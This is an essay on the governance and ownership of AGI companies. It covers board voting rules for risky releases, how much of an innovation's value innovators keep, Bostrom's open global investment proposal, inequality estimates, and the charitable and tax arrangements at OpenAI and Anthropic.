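A board lowers the risk of error from 0.20 to 0.058 only if its directors err independently. If the founder sits on the board of five and two other directors always vote with him, those three form a majority, so the founder decides everything and the risk returns to 0.20. If only one director always votes with him, the risk is still about 0.10.

A shared incentive can do the same damage even if no one is loyal to the founder. If all five directors own shares that will rise sharply after a release, they may all overlook the same warning for the same reason, in which case their five votes are no more informative than one.

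Outside directors may also add little independent judgement, because they rely on the chief executive for what they know about the company. Adams and colleagues found that companies whose chief executive helped choose the directors had no more variable results than others. They suggest this may be because the balance of power among managers matters more than the board's power over the chief executive. Returns were steadier where a second manager sat on the board. For an AI company, this suggests that a chief scientist with a board vote and her own access to the test results might be more useful than several distinguished outsiders.

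Similar thinking makes a dangerous release more likely when directors decide together, because most of them must be wrong before it happens, but less likely across rival companies, where one mistaken company is enough. If all five rivals relied on the same flawed safety test, they would all be wrong together 20% of the time, so the chance of at least one dangerous release would be 20% instead of 67%. AI companies share some methods and differ in others, so the true figure probably lies in between.

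### The cost of more vetoes

A company could make dangerous releases even rarer by requiring more of its directors to agree. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) shows that requiring more votes also makes a committee reject more good projects. The table applies the paper's formula to a board of five whose members are each right 80% of the time.

| Approvals needed | Chance of approving a dangerous release | Chance of blocking a safe release |
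|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

The best voting rule depends on how common dangerous releases are and how much harm they do compared with the good that safe ones do. Suppose one proposed release in a hundred is dangerous. If a dangerous release does 100 times as much harm as a safe one does good, a simple majority is best. At 1,000 times, the board should require four of its five members to approve, and at 10,000 times, all five. At a million times, even a unanimous board would approve too many dangerous releases, so it should refuse every release until it has a more reliable way to tell which ones are dangerous.

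Blocking the release of a safe system harms patients if the system would have helped doctors find a treatment sooner. Agreement also takes time. If five reviewers each need a month and work one after another, a safe system waits five months. They could work at the same time, but then all five would spend a month on even a system that the first would have rejected.

Requiring many approvals is also a bad rule for stopping something. Suppose a system is already causing harm, and each of five directors has an 80% chance of recognizing the danger. The chance of a shutdown is only 33% if all five must agree, but almost 100% if any one of them can order it. A company worried about catastrophe should therefore make it hard to release a system and easy to withdraw one, though withdrawal is impossible once people have downloaded copies of the model.

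Vetoes in one company also do little to protect the public if a rival with a single owner releases a similar system first. The public would then face at least the rival's 20% chance of error.

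## Who receives the benefits

Even if AGI is safe and nobody uses it to seize power, its profits will go to either one person or many shareholders. This difference matters less if most of AGI's value goes to customers, who usually gain far more from a new technology than the company that sells it.

### How much an innovator keeps

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created since the Second World War. Most of the rest reached customers through lower prices. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of his paper, innovators captured about 7% of the gains in the first year. These profits then shrank by about 20% a year, for reasons such as expiring patents, imitation and better products.

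Suppose an invention is worth 100 a year to society. The inventor receives 7 in the first year, 5.6 in the second and about 4.5 in the third. After 15 years the inventor has received about 34 of the 1,500 the invention has produced, or a little over 2%.

If AGI followed this pattern, its ownership would determine who gets 2% of the value. Even an owner who gave everything away would raise the public's share only from 98% to 100%. Nordhaus counted only profits above the normal return on investment, which shareholders could have earned elsewhere.

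A monopolist could keep much more than a fiftieth of the value. In the textbook case, demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and extra copies cost nothing to make. A monopolist who charges everyone the same price then keeps 50 of every 100 units of potential value. Customers get 25, and the other 25 are lost because some people who would have benefited don't buy at that price. In this case, ownership determines who receives half of the potential value.

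### What would make AGI more like a monopoly

Profits last longer when competitors can't copy a product. NBER contrasts drug companies, whose patents may let them keep a large share of the gains, with weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public and nobody can charge much for it. Software is usually closer to weather forecasting because it is expensive to write but cheap to reproduce. A trained AI model is cheap to copy too, but a developer can keep it on its own servers and sell only the answers.

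A developer whose AGI improved itself might stay ahead indefinitely, so its profits wouldn't shrink by 20% a year as competitors caught up. It could keep even more of the gains if it had most of the world's advanced chips, or knew enough about its customers to charge each one the most they would pay. It might also stop selling its best system and use it to compete with its own customers in law, medicine or finance.

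For now, competition gives users a lot for little or no money. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. OpenAI reportedly expects 122 million subscribers in 2026, helped by an $8 plan (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). Most users therefore don't subscribe, although OpenAI now earns some advertising revenue from them.

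Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so they expect AI companies to keep large profits. In the late 1990s, investors overestimated how much internet and computer companies would keep. Nordhaus calculated that the rise in those companies' market value, about $6 trillion, would have made sense if they could keep 90% of the value they created. By his own estimates of what innovators keep, the rise should have been about $400 billion.

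Even if developers keep very little, some people could still lose from AGI, because cheap products don't help much if you have lost your wages. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, models how income might shift from people to AGI. In one version, output depends on human labour, AGI labour, human-owned capital and AGI capital, with exponents α, β, γ and δ for their importance. The share of income going to AGI is:

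(β + δ) / (α + β + γ + δ)

With exponents of 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, AGI earns 20% of all income. If AGI took over most of the work and the exponents became 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, it would earn 80%. The exponents are assumptions, so the formula doesn't predict that this will happen. In another version, production needs people and machines in fixed proportions, and wages hold up as long as human labour is the scarcer input.

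The AGI's owner would presumably collect income from it, but so could every business that rented it. Workers would lose about the same amount in wages whether the developer was a corporation or one person, but the type of ownership would affect how many people had profits to replace their wages.

### Control without most of the profits

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through supervoting shares, but those shares carry a claim to only about 13% of the profits. In terms of who gets the money, Meta is therefore much closer to a company with many shareholders than to one with a sole owner.

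Financial Express reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei would each own 3.2% of Anthropic's Class A shares after a public offering, and that the other five founders have similar stakes. Together, the seven founders would own about 22% of the class, but less than 22% of the company, because Anthropic has other classes of shares. The founders' control of key votes comes from a separate share.

A controller could take more than these figures show. He could have the company pay him more, or have it buy things from another business he owns. Courts and outside shareholders can sometimes stop this. A sole owner doesn't need to do it, since the profits are already his.

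### Open Global Investment

Bostrom would spread AGI's profits by letting people all over the world buy shares in the company or companies that build it, an arrangement he calls open global investment. Governments could buy shares too. Pension funds, charities and sovereign wealth funds (state investment funds) would hold shares for people who can't invest for themselves.

In his example, anyone could buy shares with one vote each. Shares with more votes might go only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and the most powerful shares could go to founders and other key parties. A person whose government rejected the framework could still receive profits but would have less say. No country could own more than some high limit, perhaps 20%.

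A company with enormous profits would tempt governments to seize it. Bostrom wants the host government to promise not to nationalize the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Ideally, the government would write these promises into laws and treaties. The company could also put data centres in several countries, so that no single government could take all of them.

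He even suggests giving foreign countries cryptographic keys to the data centres, which would run only while enough of those countries kept sending approval. If nine countries had keys and the data centres needed six approvals, any four could shut them down by refusing. This would discourage the host from seizing the company, though it would also give other governments a way to threaten it.

Bostrom also argues that politicians and rich people who owned shares would have a personal reason to defend the company's property rights. He thinks using existing property law may be more reliable than setting up a new international institution, and much quicker.

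The host government would still regulate the company and could block dangerous products, vet employees, or halt work on more capable models until the company met safety standards. Because AI may change faster than governments can legislate, Bostrom suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, or placing officials inside the company. The company's board would also meet more often than most boards and have more resources for internal oversight.

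He intends all this for the period before full superintelligence, after which people might need a very different system. When he wrote, in June 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private. Anthropic has since listed its shares, and so has SpaceX, which owns xAI. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially to go public but hadn't decided when, Eadicicco and Duffy report. Ordinary investors can therefore share in more of the profits than they could in 2025, but they have gained little control at Anthropic and SpaceX.

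If people have to buy shares in an AGI company rather than being given them, those who already have savings benefit most. Someone with $100 to invest would have $10,000 if the shares rose a hundredfold, which wouldn't replace a lifetime of wages. New investors also pay a price that already includes the profits other investors expect, so most of the gain from AGI may go to people who bought much earlier.

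### How unequal the profits would be

Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to compare his plan with a US national project. The coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates that share ownership worldwide has a Gini of about 0.90 to 0.92. A project that benefited only Americans, all equally, would have a Gini of about 0.96. Sole ownership would have a Gini of almost exactly 1.

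Small differences between these Gini values correspond to large differences in how many people share the profits. If a fraction *p* of the world's people share something equally and everyone else has none of it, the Gini is 1 − *p*. A Gini of 0.92 is therefore as unequal as 8% of people, about 650 million, sharing all the profits equally. A Gini of 0.96 is about as unequal as the roughly 340 million people in the United States sharing them all equally. With a sole owner, one person receives all the profits.

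Bostrom got his Gini for shares by slightly raising the Gini for all wealth, 0.89. Data on share ownership suggest that he raised it too little. According to Federal Reserve figures, the richest 1% of American households own about half of the country's household shareholdings, the next 9% own more than a third, and the poorer half own about 1%. That gives a Gini of at least 0.87 within the United States, where about 58% of families own some shares, including through retirement accounts.

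The rest of the calculation needs the inequality among shareholders themselves. If people without shares are 42% of Americans and the overall Gini is 0.87, it is about 0.77 among those who have some. Suppose it is the same among shareholders worldwide, who make up a fraction *p* of all people. The world Gini is then:

1 − *p* × (1 − 0.77)

Bostrom's 0.92 requires about 35% of the world's people to own shares. If fewer than about 18% (1.5 billion people) own them, share ownership is more unequal than his US national project. The United States, China and India together probably have somewhat more than half a billion individual investors. Counting everyone whose pension or government owns shares could bring the world total above 1.5 billion, but we can't be confident that his ranking is right.

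Bostrom's figure for a national project understates inequality too, because it assumes that all Americans would benefit equally. If their benefits were as unequal as their after-tax incomes, which have a Gini of roughly 0.4, the world Gini would rise from 0.96 to about 0.97. He also argues that share ownership spreads the money across more countries, whose governments can all tax it.

A founder's stake makes a company's profits more unequally distributed than shares in general. The table assumes that everyone else's shares have a Gini of 0.92, the top of Bostrom's range, or 0.96.

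| Share of the profits belonging to founders | Gini if other shares are at 0.92 | Gini if other shares are at 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 13%, as at Meta | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 22%, roughly the Anthropic founders' part of Class A | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 100%, a sole owner | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |

Spreading the founders' stakes more widely would do little for most people, because they own few or no shares. Having any outside shareholders at all is a larger improvement.

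### A windfall large enough for everyone

AGI might create so much wealth that unequal ownership would hardly matter. Bostrom imagines one person ending up with 1,000 galaxies and giving 0.1% of them, a single galaxy, to the people now alive. A galaxy with 100 billion stars would give each person about ten solar systems. Even a slightly generous owner could therefore give people everything they wanted from material wealth.

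The argument works only for astronomical wealth. Suppose AGI earned its owner $1,000 trillion a year, roughly eight times what the world now produces. 0.1% of that would come to about $120 a year per person. Giving everyone $10,000 a year would take about 8%, which is more than slight generosity.

Having several owners also helps. Suppose each very rich owner has a 50% chance of being slightly generous. With a sole owner, the chance that everyone is provided for is 50%. With ten equal owners who decide independently, the chance that at least one is generous is 99.9%. That person would have only 100 galaxies, so each of us might get one solar system instead of ten, which would still be plenty. Bostrom thinks that current investors in AI companies plausibly include at least one person who is generous enough.

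The existing charity of very rich people is an imperfect guide. Elon Musk's foundation gave away nearly $400 million in 2025, more than three-quarters of it to another nonprofit he founded, which runs a school in Texas, according to the Indonesian newspaper JawaPos's *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026). That is less than 0.05% of his $902 billion fortune in December 2026. But the foundation also has about $16 billion in assets, nearly 2% of that fortune, so he has set aside much more than 0.1%. Whether he counts as slightly generous depends on whether we count money when he sets it aside or when it reaches people outside his organizations.

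Bostrom has several reservations about the windfall argument. We might not be free to use all those galaxies, for example if somebody else already has a claim to them. Generous people, charities and governments might also behave differently once the world had changed so much. And some people want more than others have, rather than a fixed amount, so no windfall could satisfy everyone.

He also doubts that the prospect of future generosity would reassure anyone now. A government that feared being left behind might still race to develop the technology or sabotage the leader. Owning shares might reassure it more, because it could see what it owned. Sharing the windfall would also leave a sole owner's power intact, so people who depended on his gifts would have little protection if he changed his mind.

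### OpenAI's foundation

Owners can promise in advance to share their profits. OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has the largest stake set aside for charity at any AI company. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) cites a tax filing, reported by the New York Times, that put the foundation's assets at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. Of this, $140.2 billion was equity in the business and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares.

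In October 2025 OpenAI said the foundation's stake was about 26%, not counting those rights. In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If the foundation bought none of the new shares and had no protection against dilution, its stake fell to about 22%, worth about $190 billion.

The foundation has a legal duty to use this wealth for its charitable mission, and the state attorneys general can take it to court if it doesn't. But it can largely decide when to spend the money. In 2025 it awarded about $41 million, or 0.02% of its year-end assets, to more than 200 organizations. It approved $1 billion in grants over about eight months in 2026 and has paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation, so it doesn't have to follow the rule that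 American private foundations must generally give away about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion.

OpenAI's nonprofit would have received much more from a windfall under the old structure, which capped investors' profits and left the rest to the nonprofit. Suppose the caps had added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI made $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion, compared with $2.2 trillion from a 22% stake. If OpenAI made $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, compared with $220 billion now. The nonprofit's rights to extra shares might narrow the gap in a windfall. OpenAI also argued that it couldn't raise enough money with the caps in place, so keeping them might have left less profit to share.

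### The Anthropic founders' pledge

The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's seven founders pledged in the company's stock-market filing to dedicate 80% of their shares to charitable causes. Investors might be able to sue if the pledge was false when the founders made it. But if the founders later changed their minds, probably nobody could force them to give the shares away unless they had also signed contracts with particular charities.

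Shares already given to a charity are different, because the founders can't take them back. Financial Express mentions 4.6 million shares in donor-advised funds, which are accounts that legally belong to a charity but let the donor recommend grants. If all these shares came from Dario Amodei, he had completed about 2% of his pledge before Anthropic went public. He can still vote the shares in these funds. A founder can therefore give away nearly all the money and keep control, which is another way of separating votes from profits.

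Anthropic has also promised 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, which could support nonprofits, help workers who lose their jobs or pay groups of people directly. Musk suggested giving the shares straight to the public instead. Counting the founders' pledge and a programme that matches employees' donations, about 20% of Anthropic's shares would serve public purposes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

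The board may add another 2% of the shares to the fund for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. If the value grew tenfold, the board could make five additions if Anthropic measures each rise from the previous threshold, or 18 if it measures each from the baseline. The fund would then have 15% or 41% of the shares. As of October, Anthropic hadn't published the thresholds, and the board doesn't have to add anything.

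Anthropic would own the public benefit fund, so its promise depends more on the company's future leaders than the OpenAI Foundation's stake does. The plan still needed shareholders' approval when dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Commits 5% Stake To New Public Benefit Fund* (2026) described it. A sole owner could make such a promise without anyone's approval, and could also break it unless he had given someone else the right to enforce it.

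### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits, before anyone knows which of them will succeed. The contract would apply only to profits above a set fraction of the world's total output, so a company with ordinary success would owe little or nothing. The rate would rise with profits.

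Suppose a company agreed to give away 20% of any annual profits above 1% of world output, a threshold of about $1.2 trillion at present. If it made $5 trillion in a year, it would owe 20% of the $3.8 trillion above the threshold, which is $760 billion, or a little over $90 for each person in the world. No company has come close to making such profits, so signing would cost little in expectation and might win the company some goodwill.

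A signed Windfall Clause would be legally binding, unlike a founder's statement of intent, but no leading AI developer is known to have signed one. The contract would need terms defining who could sue and preventing the company from moving profits into businesses it didn't cover. A sole owner could sign the same contract more easily than a corporation could, because there would be no shareholders to object to the cost.

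### Taxes

Governments can collect a share of a company's profits without any promise from its owners. The United States taxes corporate profits at 21%, whether one person owns the shares or millions do. That rate is close to the fraction of Anthropic's shares that would serve public purposes if everyone kept the promises described above. Companies reduce their tax bills through deductions and by moving profits abroad, but they can't just decide to stop paying.

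Ownership matters more for the taxes that shareholders pay. A sole owner could leave the profits in the company and live on borrowed money, which would delay his personal taxes for years. If he died without selling, American law would cancel the capital gains tax on the company's increase in value during his life, though his estate might still owe estate tax. A corporation that pays dividends creates taxable income sooner, but many of its shares belong to pension funds, which usually pay no tax on dividends.

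Tax revenue would be spread unevenly between countries, a problem that wide share ownership partly avoids. An American company pays most of its profit tax to the United States, which Bostrom admits would give other countries a reason to prefer an international project. Other countries can still tax their residents' dividends and spending on AI. He suggests that if the windfall were vast, foreign aid of less than 1% of national income could provide for everyone, but American voters would have to agree to send the money abroad.

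A government could also own part of the company. OpenAI was discussing this with the Trump administration in June 2026, Mint reported, but the terms weren't public. A public stake would give taxpayers a share of future profits without a new tax. It would also give the government a financial interest in the company's success, which might lead it to regulate the company less strictly.

Bostrom's plan makes heavy taxes harder to introduce. He counts ordinary taxes among its advantages, but he wants governments to rule out confiscatory taxes and influential people to own shares so that they will resist such taxes. If AGI replaced most human work, a very high tax on its profits might be the main way to support people who had neither wages nor shares. For this reason, Stiefenhofer calls for steeply rising taxes and regular payments to everyone. Investors might see the same tax as the confiscation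 Bostrom promised to protect them from.

A sole owner would have fewer voters on his side than a company with millions of shareholders, since nobody else's pension would depend on his profits. That could make a tax on him more popular. But he could spend his whole fortune fighting the tax, and if the government relied on his AI, he could threaten to switch it off.
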